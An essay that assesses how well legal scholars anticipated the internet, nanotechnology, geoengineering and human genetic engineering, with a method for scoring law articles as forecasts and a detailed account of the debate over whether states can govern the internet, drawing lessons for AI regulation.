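# How well did legal scholars anticipate new technologies? The internet, nanotechnology, geoengineering and human genetic engineering, with lessons for AI rules

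## Why do lawyers write about technologies that do not exist yet?

Anticipatory legal scholarship is law and policy writing about a technology that does not yet exist or is not yet in wide use. Law professors write most of it. A typical article describes a coming device or technique and whom it might help or harm, assesses whether existing law could cope, and proposes rules. Lawyers wrote about the internet when few households had a connection, about molecular machines that nobody has ever built, about cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere, and about changing the genes of future children. The oldest of this work dates from the 1970s and much of the rest from the 1990s and 2000s, so readers can now compare it with what happened. That comparison is useful because legislators are drafting many rules for artificial intelligence, some of them for systems that nobody has built yet.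 *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–24 US Congress alone.

Writing about future technologies is unusual for lawyers, because courts decide disputes about past events and most legal scholarship stays close to the courts. *Imagining the Legal Landscape*, Jennifer Mnookin and Richard Re's foreword to a 2016 symposium on the law of 2030, concedes that distant problems rarely allow confident claims or worked-out solutions. It defends looking ahead because an improbable scenario can still be worth preparing for, and an imagined future can expose something that lawyers have overlooked in the present. The symposium's contributors wrote about robot police, home kits for designing microbes and a device that records its owner's whole life. Mnookin and Re expected some of these predictions to fail and accepted that, since a warning is partly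 meant to make people change course.

Bennett Moses (2007), *Recurring Dilemmas*, argues that technology raises legal questions because some inventions let people do new things, which legislators and judges did not have in mind when they made the existing rules. An electric can opener only saves time and changes no law, but in vitro fertilisation produced an embryo outside the body, which was a new kind of thing. Bennett Moses sorts the resulting problems into four kinds. First, a new practice may need a law of its own, as railways did. Second, it may be unclear how existing law applies. When businesses took up computers in the mid-twentieth century, for example, lawyers asked whether data in a machine counted as "writing" under the old statutes on wills. Third, an existing rule may apply too broadly or too narrowly. Fourth, a rule may rest on a fact that is no longer true. Lawyers can ask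 these questions before the technology exists, and the early literature on nanotechnology, like that on computing and in vitro fertilisation, was full of hypothetical cases without answers.

Sometimes a single demonstration prompts lawyers to write about a future technology. Tranter's *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* describes how Dolly, the sheep that Scottish scientists cloned in 1996, came to represent hopes and fears about human cloning and stem cells, and how Western countries made laws to secure the future they preferred.

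### Neighbouring kinds of writing

Legal writing about future technologies overlaps with forecasting, but forecasters ask only whether and when a technology will arrive. Lawyers usually take that answer from engineers and ask what would follow in court or in parliament, even if they think the technology unlikely. Stokes, in *Beyond Evidence*, contrasts treating the future as a matter of probability and effect with treating it as a wider set of possibilities that already influence the present. Much legal writing takes the second approach. Some behavioural scientists prefer to measure how people react to speculative technologies. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) calls for experiments to do this, and cites pollsters who asked the public about uses of nanotechnology well before those uses were possible. Legal authors mostly reason from statutes, court decisions and analogies.

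Ethics is closer to legal scholarship, since ethicists also ask what people ought to do with an invention. Lawyers must also say who may sue, who must pay, which official decides and what happens to someone who disobeys. Ryan Calo, a law professor, draws a similar line between law and science and technology studies, the academic field that examines how technology and society shape each other. In his 2025 book, as quoted by Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, he writes that law "must decide who owes what to whom."

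Most law, though, responds to problems that have already appeared. In 1930 some 7,300 people died on British roads, in a country with no driving test, no highway code and no coherent system of road signs, according to Tes' *Wheels of change*. Parliament passed a Road Traffic Act that year. A lawyer commenting on the Act had casualty figures to work from, whereas one writing about motor traffic in 1890 would have had none and would have been doing anticipatory scholarship.

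### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Under what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, people can still control a technology early in its life but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and costly.

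The car shows both halves of this problem. In May 1906 a member of the House of Commons asked what the government would do about complaints against motor cars. Hansard (1906), the official record of debates, shows that farmers in Cheshire were bothered by the dust that cars raised from country roads in dry weather. A government of that time could have shaped motoring much as it liked, but it could hardly have known what to ask for. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from Australia's learned academies, lists some of the problems that came later, including accidents, congestion, sedentary living and the land that roads take up. By then people had chosen homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive, which made motoring harder to change.

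Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, such as keeping several technical options available, because a society that depends on one technology has little room to correct a mistake. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his work, a good part of which is about remedies. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews forty years of regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but more severe for some technologies than others. Regulators can foresee the harm from a new product when it arises in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant from a chimney. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse in advance, but competent organisations run them and engineers can build in layers of backup. Control has been less successful where the harm depends on how people respond to an invention, or where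 the technology is a broad capability with no fixed use.

The pacing problem is the complaint that technology changes faster than law. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, takes his definition from the writer Larry Downes, who held that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". For example, the US Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, before most people had email and before providers could cheaply store years of it. Scientific American explains that the Act treated messages left on a provider's server for more than 180 days as abandoned, and investigators could obtain them without a warrant. Storage later became cheap, and people stopped deleting their email. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* describes bills from 2015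 that would have required a warrant regardless of a message's age, but Congress enacted none of them.

Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem, though Thierer treats it as more or less a restatement. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1906 the main harm it knew of from cars would still have been the dust they raised.

Scholars also disagree about how much of the gap is inevitable. Dickinson attributes part of it to procedure, because US agencies must produce layers of analysis, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits before they can issue a rule. Calo goes further and counts the pacing problem as part of a "myth" that new technology is ungovernable. In a review of Calo's book (*Book review*, 2026), Wu accepts that the problem is real but observes that European legislators regulated anyway, while the United States used it as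 a reason to hold back.

### Regulate early, or wait and see

People draw opposite conclusions from these two problems. One camp would regulate early, while a technology is small and its makers have little invested. The strongest version of this is the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that an innovation is harmless before they introduce it. (Thierer, who opposes the principle, calls its outlines murky and says that scholars who favour it tend to prefer other names, such as "anticipatory governance".) The other camp would wait. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander 2017) gives an example from 2016, when the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects with a network connection. Privacy advocates wanted legal limits on tracking users, while IBM's advice was to "Wait and see."

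Both camps can use the dilemma to support their case. Those who would wait can argue that lawmakers know too little about a technology early on. Texas Instruments introduced a pocket calculator in 1967, and Chander remarks that rules for calculators from that year would have been inadequate for the computers that soon followed. Early rules can also favour the first company in a market. When Wisconsin legalised delivery robots in 2017, one legislator apparently set the 80-pound limit by doubling the weight of a single company's robot, and a rival's robot was too heavy to qualify.

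Dickinson's example is the US computer crime statute of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers and then extended in 1996 to practically every machine on the internet. Courts disagreed for decades over whether an employee who broke an office computer policy had committed a federal crime, until the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in 2021. Dickinson would leave new technologies to the general law of fraud, contract and injury, and let judges adapt it case by case.

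One argument for acting early is that technologies become entrenched. Parson notes that people were driving millions of dirty cars before anyone began to clean them up. People who favor waiting also assume that somebody will be able to solve the problem later, a point Chander takes from the internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain.

### Four technologies

**The internet.** Engineers had linked computers since the late 1960s, and Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web in 1989. Lawyers wrote about computer networks in the 1980s, and many more did so from the early 1990s. They imagined a network on which anyone could publish to the whole world, and some doubted that national governments could control it. Most of their readers had never seen it. Pew Research Center found that in 1995, 14% of US adults had internet access and 42% had never heard of the internet. It also found that only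 21% of people online that year had used the Web, compared with 73% a year later. The United Nations agency for digital technologies now estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of humanity, use the internet (ITU, 2026).

**Nanotechnology.** The word covers two different things. The first is molecular manufacturing, in which programmable molecular machines would build objects atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and law journals were carrying articles about it by the mid-1990s. Nobody has built such machines. The second is nanomaterials, which have structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Manufacturers sell these in large quantities, including the titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen and the carbon nanotubes that strengthen plastics.

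**Geoengineering.** Large volcanic eruptions throw sulphur into the upper atmosphere and cool the Earth for a year or two. Solar geoengineering would cool it deliberately, for instance by using aircraft to release reflective particles in the stratosphere. Scientists have discussed the idea since the 1970s, when lawyers were already writing about cloud seeding and other ways of changing the weather. Legal articles on solar geoengineering appeared in the 1990s and multiplied after 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research into it. Scientists have since run many computer simulations and a few small outdoor trials, but no government has deployed the technique.

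**Human genetic engineering.** Biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, and lawyers were soon asking whether parents might one day choose a child's traits. Doctors can now alter cells in a patient's body in ways the patient's children do not inherit, and British and American regulators approved one such treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so descendants inherit the changes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. No health regulator has licensed germline editing as a treatment.

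These technologies were at different stages when lawyers began writing about them. An author in 1995 could already use the internet, but had to guess what would happen once everybody else did. Molecular manufacturing was hypothetical and still is. Solar geoengineering needs mostly familiar things, such as sulphur and high-flying aircraft, so lawyers had to guess whether anybody would decide to use it. Human germline editing was hypothetical for more than forty years, until news of the first gene-edited babies broke in 2018.

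### Legal terms and law reviews

The rules that these scholars proposed take a few standard forms. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers, and normally only another statute can change it. A treaty is a binding agreement between states. It does not bind a state that never joins, which is a serious gap if that state sprays aerosols into the stratosphere. Legislatures often leave the detail to a specialised body such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which issues agency rules. These have the force of law within the limits that the statute sets.

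Liability applies after a harm occurs. A court orders whoever is legally responsible to pay for it, and the prospect of paying gives people a reason to be careful. Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes that no court enforces directly but that firms and scientists often follow. A moratorium is a temporary halt, either through a legal ban or a voluntary promise. In 1974, leading biologists sought a voluntary moratorium when they asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

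Many of the proposals appeared in law reviews, which law schools publish. In the United States, students choose and edit the articles in most of these journals, sometimes with advice from professors. Authors commonly send a manuscript to many reviews at once, and few reviews require approval from outside experts, which a scientific journal would require. Some issues grow out of a symposium with invited speakers; the one that Chander introduced filled two issues with 21 papers. Student editors check footnotes line by line, so they look closely at claims about what a court decided, but a prediction about what molecular machines will do in twenty years can be published without any engineer having read it.

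## How can a law article be scored as a forecast?

A law article about a future technology usually contains several predictions, and some can come true while others fail, so a scorer has to separate them first. In a 1994 article about email, for example, a scholar might write that most households will have email by 2005. This is an arrival claim, a prediction that a technology will come, in what form and when. She might add that swindlers will use email to reach pensioners. This is an effects claim, a prediction of who will use a technology and what good or harm will follow. If she writes that prosecutors can convict the swindlers under ordinary fraud law, she is making a legal-fit claim, a prediction about whether existing law will cope. If she also wants the government to license email providers, she is making a regime claim, a proposal for rules or institutions with the prediction that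 they would work.

Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. Surveys and sales figures can settle most arrival claims, and crime records might settle the one about swindlers. Later court decisions are the best evidence for claims about legal fit. New statutes are weaker evidence, because legislatures sometimes pass a law when the old one would have been enough. A regime claim is partly opinion. If a government licenses email providers, people can check whether fraud falls, but not whether the government *ought* to license them.

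Four verdicts are enough to score the claims in a law article. A claim held if later events matched its substance, and partly held if only some of it came true or it came true in a weaker form. It failed if events contradicted it. It is not yet testable if its date has not arrived, the situation it describes has never come about, or nobody has tried what it proposes.

### Famous forecasts and forgotten ones

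The choice of articles matters as much as the verdicts, and famous articles are the easiest to find. The New Statesman (2016) marked 25 years of the public web by collecting wrong predictions, including a scoffing article in Newsweek. Quartz led a similar collection with Bill Gates's "wallet PC" and the internet sceptic Clifford Stoll. These lists cannot give a success rate, because journalists picked the items for being strikingly right or wrong. Legal scholarship has the same problem, since lawyers still cite a few old articles about the internet and have forgotten most of the others.

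Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* provides a wider sample for the early internet, with more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Its model was a 1983 book by Ithiel de Sola Pool, who used speeches, official documents and marketing from the early telephone age to see what people had expected of the telephone. Pew suggested doing the same for the internet, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*. In 2003 Janna Quitney Anderson, a professor at Elon, began the project with 65 students and a little over $30,000 from Pew.

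According to Elon University, the team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" (400 experts in Pew's account) and eight months searching books, periodicals, newspapers and the web for their predictions. They also logged predictions by anyone else they came across, and ended up with material from nearly 500 publications. They left out any statement without a clear publication date. Several subject headings are legal, such as copyright, defamation, privacy and jurisdiction.

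The sample has limits. Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who both wrote books of predictions, are overrepresented. Many statements come from press reports, and the reporters may have garbled them. The team drew up its list of names in 2003, which probably favoured people who were still well known by then. Lawyers are hard to separate out because Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* puts them in one category with legislators and other politicians. A single coder made each classification, and one colleague checked it. Most importantly, the team did not mark the predictions right or wrong, since it thought most were too recent to judge, so anyone who wants a success rate has to do the marking.

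### What makes a claim hard to score

Many of the entries have no deadline. In 1994 David Johnson, a Washington lawyer who had helped to draft the email privacy statute of 1986, wrote that as networks connected, there would be more boundaries between private and public spaces online. According to Elon University's entry for him, this would strain privacy protections and lead to more disputes. He did not say when this would happen or how many more disputes there would be, so almost any increase would make the forecast correct.

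Pew avoided this in a 2004 survey of 1,286 technology experts by putting dates into the statements they judged. One statement was that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and that this would increase trust in society. Many experts accepted the first half and rejected the second, so a fair scorer would have to mark the halves separately. Dating the statements also doesn't make the respondents representative. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Digital Life 2020*, caution that the experts in this long-running series were volunteers whose views cannot be generalized to anyone else.

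Other authors hedge their predictions. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote in 1994 that it "may be unnecessary" to protect free expression in a constitution when the network routes around censorship. The word "may" makes that claim hard to prove wrong. But the passage that Elon University reproduces also contains a prediction without a hedge, which readers can check: that courts would not be able to give businesses predictable verdicts on technology.

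A conditional claim may be quite definite about what would follow but remain untestable until its condition is met. A lawyer might predict that if one country sprayed particles into the stratosphere, its neighbours would demand compensation. No country has done so, so the claim can't be tested yet, however old it is. Similarly, if no state ever signed a proposed treaty, a scorer can record that governments ignored it, but that is little evidence of whether it would have worked.

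Warnings are even harder to score, because a good one may prevent the thing it warns of. Pew Research Center notes that people who made predictions about the printing press, radio and television were trying to prepare their world for what was coming. Computer experts warned in the 1990s that old software would misread the year 2000, companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. It would be unreasonable to count that warning as a failure, but any author whose disaster never came could claim to have averted it. A warning of a disaster that never came should therefore count as a failure unless there is evidence that somebody acted on it.

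Hindsight can also distort the score. In 1991 Tim Berners-Lee described the web as a way of sharing information within international teams. He was explaining what he had built it for, but because of that description the New Statesman later included him among the people who failed to grasp what the web would do. Hindsight can flatter an author too, if a reader who knows the outcome searches an old article for the one sentence that fits. The best protection is to settle what a sentence meant from the text around it before looking at what happened.

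Commonplace predictions also look clever in hindsight. Before Anderson's project, a colleague at Elon analysed several hundred predictions from 1993 to 1995. Worries about security and privacy were one of the main themes, according to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*. A lawyer who correctly predicted privacy trouble in 1995 was therefore one of many people who did.

### Frank Easterbrook's 1996 lecture

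Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, gave one of the best-known early lectures on internet law at a symposium there. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, told a room of specialists that their subject hardly deserved to exist. A former dean had been proud that Chicago offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Some cases are about selling horses and others about people whom horses have kicked, and a student learns more by taking general courses on sales and on injuries. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computer networks. (The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who replied in *The Law of the Horse*, summed up the message as "Go home".)

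Five claims from the lecture, with a verdict on each:

| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' predictions about new technology are usually false | A forecast about forecasts | Not yet testable |
| Ordinary property law covers most conduct online | Legal fit | Partly held |
| Property rights in domain names are workable and would let people bargain | Regime | Held |
| Computers could negotiate copying terms and payment automatically | Regime | Partly held |
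| China must follow the international consensus to get access | Effects | Failed |

Easterbrook said in a lecture that the predictions lawyers make about new technology are "highly likely to be false", and he called his own worthless. He based his argument on the photocopier. By 1995 it was decades old and well understood, yet judges still disagreed about when a researcher could copy a journal article, and the Supreme Court had once split four to four on the question. Since the law was so far behind photocopiers, he saw little chance of tailoring it to computers. One lecture cannot test his claim about lawyers' predictions. That would take a fair sample of them, each scored for accuracy.

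Easterbrook therefore looked for rules that would do little damage if he turned out to be wrong. If Congress does not know whether authors should control the electronic transmission of their work, he would give them that right, because an author who prefers free distribution can allow it. Without the right, an author who wanted to charge would have to negotiate with everyone who passed the work on. This reasoning resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open, and it has held up well. Many authors now keep their rights and give their work away under standard licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. The argument is weaker for old works whose owners cannot be traced, because nobody can ask them for permission.

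Easterbrook said that "most behavior in cyberspace is easy to classify under current property principles," and that others must respect any conditions people attach to what they put online. Publishers still work on that assumption when they apply ordinary contract law to AI systems, which nobody at the symposium had seen. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford 2026) reports that some have added contracts to their websites that allow copying only for search, and that they plan to sue AI companies that copy more and refuse to pay.

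Easterbrook had doubted that the country needed a new statute against tampering with copy protection, but Congress passed one in 1998. The claim only partly held, because legislators chose not to rely on the old law, though their choice does not prove that it would have failed.

In 1996 anyone could register an unused domain name on a first-come, first-served basis. For example, www.clinton96.org was a satire of the president's campaign. Easterbrook wanted proper property rights in domain names, perhaps with auctions or an initial allocation by trademark, and a market where owners could resell them. He expected countries to agree on this more easily than on patents or copyright.

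He said that what he knew about cyberspace would be "outdated in five years (if not five months)". His knowledge of domain names was outdated in about three years. In 1999 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, created a dispute policy that lets a trademark owner recover a domain name from someone who registered it in bad faith. WIPO has resolved over 80,000 cases in 25 years and handled more than 6,200 in 2025, its highest number yet. It now also resolves disputes for the domains of 87 countries and territories. Domain names are also resold, and one party to a 2025 case defended its name as part of a portfolio of "brandable" ones.

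WIPO calls the policy a success, but WIPO runs the service, and its record caseload also means that many people still register other people's trademarks as domain names. Most names are still assigned first come, first served rather than by auction. But Easterbrook was right that such details mattered far less than having property rights at all.

**Automatic licences.** In 1996, some journals printed a line asking readers to send 50 cents for every page they copied, but hardly anyone did. Easterbrook asked, "Do you tape two quarters to a post card and mail it?" He proposed that each computer file carry its own instructions on copying and payment. A standards body might write twenty sets of terms, and computers would handle the licensing automatically, much as two modems set a connection speed.

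People did start paying for music and films online, but mostly through shops and subscriptions run by single companies. Something close to Easterbrook's design arrived in September 2025 with Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that publishers use to state in machine-readable form the terms on which others may use their pages. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) mentions possible terms such as attribution and a fee for each visit by a crawler, the software that collects web pages. More than 1,500 organisations endorse the standard, according to the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard* (2025).

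But a publisher gives up very little by endorsing, and the companies that would have to pay don't have to join. Search Engine Land points out that AI developers have a history of ignoring robots.txt, the older file that site owners use to tell crawlers what to leave alone.

AI firms have begun to pay for some content. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes a blanket fee that rises with the licensee's revenue. Easterbrook had praised the same arrangement in music, where collecting societies charge radio stations according to their revenue. He also thought that rival standards might compete, and *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare And Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares three companies' competing schemes. But AI firms have mostly licensed content through one-off deals, which is the slow bargaining he hoped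 computers would replace. He gave no date, so the thirty-year wait does not count against him. His claim has partly held, and it may hold more fully in a few years.

**China.** Easterbrook said that even those who hate free communication would have to join the internet on terms the other participants would accept. "China must follow the international consensus if it wants access to other nodes." (A node is a computer on the network.)

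In the same year, China's State Council required every direct link abroad to run through channels provided by the posts and telecommunications ministry (*Provisional Management Regulations for the International Connection of Computer Information Networks*, 1996). It also barred users from reading or spreading material that disturbed public order. Soon afterwards, the police ministry gave everyone on an international network 30 days to register, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Orders Net Users to Register With Police*.

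China got its access anyway and built a national filtering system, the Great Firewall. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) cites researchers who tested it from both sides of the border for nine months and found that it blocked about 311,000 domains. Freedom House's *China* gives the country 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom. Other governments have bought Chinese censorship technology. CEPA's *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship* reports that Pakistan installed a system from a Chinese firm that helps maintain the firewall.

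Easterbrook evidently meant his remark to cover more than domain names, since his previous sentence was about people who hate free communication, and in that broader sense he was wrong. The remark holds up better if it applies only to domain names, which he was discussing at the time. China did adopt the common system of addresses, and its .CN domain was among the ten country domains with the most WIPO cases in 2025.

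The mistake did little harm to the rest of the lecture, because Easterbrook distrusted his own forecasts enough to keep them out of his proposals. A trademark owner can recover a stolen domain name whatever China does with its firewall. But a lawyer who had drafted a treaty on the assumption that China would have to open up would have had to rewrite it.

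## Were lawyers right about whether states could govern the internet?

Easterbrook expected ordinary law to cope with most of what people did online. In the same year, 1996, other Americans argued that no country's law could govern the internet. John Perry Barlow argued this most forcefully in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, telling governments that they had no moral right to rule the network and no means of enforcing their will there. "Cyberspace does not lie within your borders," he wrote. The idea had some official support. Netanel's *Cyberspace Self-Governance* (2000) cites a 1997 directive in which the US president told federal agencies to recognise the internet's "tradition of bottom-up governance".

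The Washington lawyer David Johnson and the law professor David Post present the scholarly version in *Law And Borders* (1996). They observe that a message costs about the same and arrives about as fast whether it goes next door or to another continent, and that an internet address has no necessary connection with a physical place. Even a server whose name ends in .uk may be outside the United Kingdom. They argue that this breaks the connection between territory and law in four ways.

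- **Power.** Too many messages cross a border for officials to inspect, and US customs officers had already given up asking for declarations on material sent by modem. If a government set up filters, a determined user could reconfigure his connection so that he appeared to be somewhere else.
- **Effects.** Most activities affect the people nearby, which gives the local government a reason to regulate them. But a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does.
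- **Legitimacy.** If no local population has more at stake than any other, none has a better claim to make the rules. The strongest claim belongs to the people who use the network, wherever they live.
- **Notice.** Travellers who cross a border know that different laws apply on the other side. People reading a web page generally have no idea which country it comes from.

Johnson and Post proposed that the law treat cyberspace as a separate place, which people enter through a screen and usually a password. The operators and users of each part would make its rules, much as churches, clubs and stock exchanges do, and anyone who disliked the rules could leave. Governments would defer to these rules unless the rules harmed the vital interests of people who never entered cyberspace. The article therefore makes a legal-fit claim, that territorial law would fail online, and a regime claim, that rules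 made online would work better.

### Could a website know where its readers were?

Jack Goldsmith, then at the University of Chicago, wrote the best-known reply, *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He imagines a Seattle company, Digitalbook.com, that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as a download. One buyer lives in Singapore, where (he supposes) the novel is illegal pornography, and another lives in London, where the sale infringes copyright. Their email addresses do not show where they are. If Johnson and Post were right, the company could obey Singapore's law only by withdrawing the book from everyone.

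Goldsmith thought an online bookseller would eventually be able to tell where its customers were. Some adult sites already asked customers to fax or telephone proof of their age and location, and he expected such checks to become cheaper and more accurate. The bookseller would then be in the same position as a newspaper publisher, who can choose where to distribute the paper and is liable for harm it causes there.

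In December 1995, the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe had no way to block the groups only in Germany, so it blocked them for its customers worldwide. Sceptics about regulation often cited the case, but Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then offered its German customers blocking software and began to look for a way to filter the groups in Germany only.

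Lawrence Lessig offered a reason to expect more of this. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he argued that the network's software and hardware, which he called code, regulate people by making some actions easy and others impossible. Any anonymity users had came from the network's design, which engineers could change. Merchants wanted to know who was paying, and governments could require designs that made people easier to identify. Joel Reidenberg, another law professor, had earlier made a similar point under the name "Lex Informatica", according to *Reidenberg on Technology & Internet Jurisdiction* (2005).

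Lessig gave Easterbrook the same answer. He thought the internet deserved its own course because it showed how a legislature can control behaviour indirectly, by changing code. His example was pornography. A website in the 1990s could not tell that a visitor was a child, as a shop assistant usually can, but a law could require software that told it. Lessig (2006) recalls in *Code v2* that most enthusiasts thought governments could not regulate life online when he wrote the first edition, and observes that this view had since faded. Even Post (2009) came to admire the central idea, calling it rich and even profound in *Lessig's "Code" at 10*.

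The first big test came in Paris in 2000, when French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo! because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, which French law forbade. Yahoo! said it could not tell which visitors were French. The judge appointed three experts, who estimated that Yahoo! could identify about 70% of users in France from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90% if it also asked people where they were. In November he ordered the company to keep French users away from the auctions or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo! banned most such items worldwide in January 2001, but denied that the order was the reason.

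Websites now routinely use the experts' method, estimating a visitor's location from the internet address, usually without asking. Goldsmith and Lessig had both looked to digital certificates, a kind of electronic identity paper, but ordinary web users never adopted them. Even companies that want nothing to do with a foreign regulator can locate their visitors this way. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report that four of the sites fined over online safety by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, blocked visitors from the UK. A site that can block one country can also find out which countries it is serving, so Johnson and Post's claim about notice has failed.

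They were right that a determined user could appear to be somewhere else. Anyone can now do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country. Goldsmith answered this objection too, pointing out that bars still check identity cards even though some fifteen-year-olds get in with false ones. A rule can work by making something harder to get, even if some people still get it.

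Age checks follow Lessig's model closely, since a statute makes websites change their code and the new code keeps children out. But in Techdirt's *online safety act*, Paige Collings and Jillian York object that Britain's ban on social media for under-16s, planned for spring 2027, will make all users prove their age.

### How far could a state reach?

On power, Goldsmith replied that a law matters only where somebody can enforce it. The island of Tobago could pass a law for the whole world, but almost everybody could ignore it. A country can generally enforce its law against people who are on its territory or have assets there. Otherwise it must persuade a foreign court to enforce its judgment or a foreign government to extradite the offender, and extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries. Most people who publish online therefore have little to fear from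 most governments.

That leaves a gap for publishers who stay abroad. Goldsmith expected governments to fill it by targeting people and equipment at home, including internet providers, card companies and users.

China is the clearest case against Johnson and Post. They wrote that attempts to control information at the border were "likely to prove futile", at least for countries that wanted a part in global commerce. They argued that a government that wanted to keep material from its citizens would have to give up the internet, and the trade that came with it, or impose its will on the entire network. China instead built the Great Firewall and still became the world's largest exporter of goods. Goldsmith had already noted in 1998 that China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were sending traffic through filtered servers.

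Johnson and Post also thought no territorial government could handle privacy satisfactorily, because records of online activity pass through many countries at once. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, nevertheless covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. How well it works depends a good deal on where a company is. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, €1.2 billion. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no European office, €30.5 million, and Clearview called the decision unenforceable.

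Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 shows the same split in more detail. It requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Act applies to many American services with no physical presence in the UK.

The largest companies have fought Ofcom in British courts. According to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026), the three companies failed in October to overturn demands for data about their content moderation. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair says that two people from his side faced 50 lawyers in the case.

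Smaller companies abroad have often not paid their fines. Griffiths (2026) reports in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid, and Ofcom had collected £135,000, less than 2% of the total. This share is not typical of the whole industry, because Ofcom began with small, mostly overseas services that posed particular risks. Ofcom expects larger companies to pay.

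More sites changed their behaviour than the unpaid fines suggest. A site that blocks British visitors has stopped showing them its content, which was much of the aim. Ofcom (2026) also reports that one pornography provider introduced age checks as the regulator fined it £730,000. But the report that Tsai quotes lists three sites that had changed nothing.

The best-known holdout is 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously. Curcio (2026) describes the dispute in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of illegal content and its worldwide revenue, and fined it £20,000 when it did not supply them. Ofcom fined it another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly because the site had no effective age checks. Meanwhile 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington. In September 2026 a federal judge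 wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", and dismissed the case because foreign government agencies are generally immune from such suits.

The US Constitution may still shield American websites from foreign judgments. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne 2026), a partisan account by 4chan's lawyer, quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Goldsmith had described this exception in 1998. It also came up after the Yahoo! case, when a federal judge in California ruled in 2001 that the French order was unenforceable in the United States. An appeals court threw out Yahoo!'s US lawsuit in 2006 without settling the question.

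Ofcom's chief executive, whom Byrne quotes, told members of Parliament that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne calls this an admission of defeat. That is true of collecting the fines, but Britain can still act within its own territory. Ofcom can already ask a court for orders that cut off a site's British income or block the site in the UK, which are forms of domestic pressure that Goldsmith listed. It cannot get such an order merely because a company has not paid a fine, but its letter to the Lords suggests changing that.

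His forecast of how states would govern the internet has therefore held up well. Johnson and Post's claim about power was wrong about China and about companies with offices or money in the country that regulates them. It still holds for a small publisher that stays in a country that disagrees with the law and is content to lose its foreign readers.

### Many governments and one speaker

Johnson and Post's best forecast was about several states claiming authority over the same speaker. In the mid-1990s Minnesota's attorney general asserted a right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page because people in Minnesota could reach it. Johnson and Post pointed out that any government could use the same argument. If Minnesota could do this, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every web page would be subject to every country's law.

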